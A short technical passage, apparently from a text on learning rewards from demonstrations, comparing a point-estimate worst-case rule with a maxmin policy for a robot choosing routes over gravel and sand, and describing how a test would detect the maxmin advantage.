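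The worst-value rule says what to do about the unseen terrain, but it still needs weights for gravel and sand. Say it uses a single guess that fits the evidence, −0.1 for gravel and −0.5 for sand. It then takes the gravel route and expects −0.4. If the weights are really the other way round, the robot gets −2.0. The maxmin policy takes two cells of each and can't do worse than −1.2. (Using the separate minima, −0.5 for both, doesn't help the simpler rule, because the three familiar routes then tie at −2.0.)

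Neither planner crosses unseen terrain here, so a count of crossings would not show the difference between them. The average result would not show it either, because the gravel route also averages −1.2 if the guess is right half the time. To detect the advantage, a test has to fix the demonstration, draw many rewards consistent with it for the familiar terrains, and compare each policy's lowest true value.
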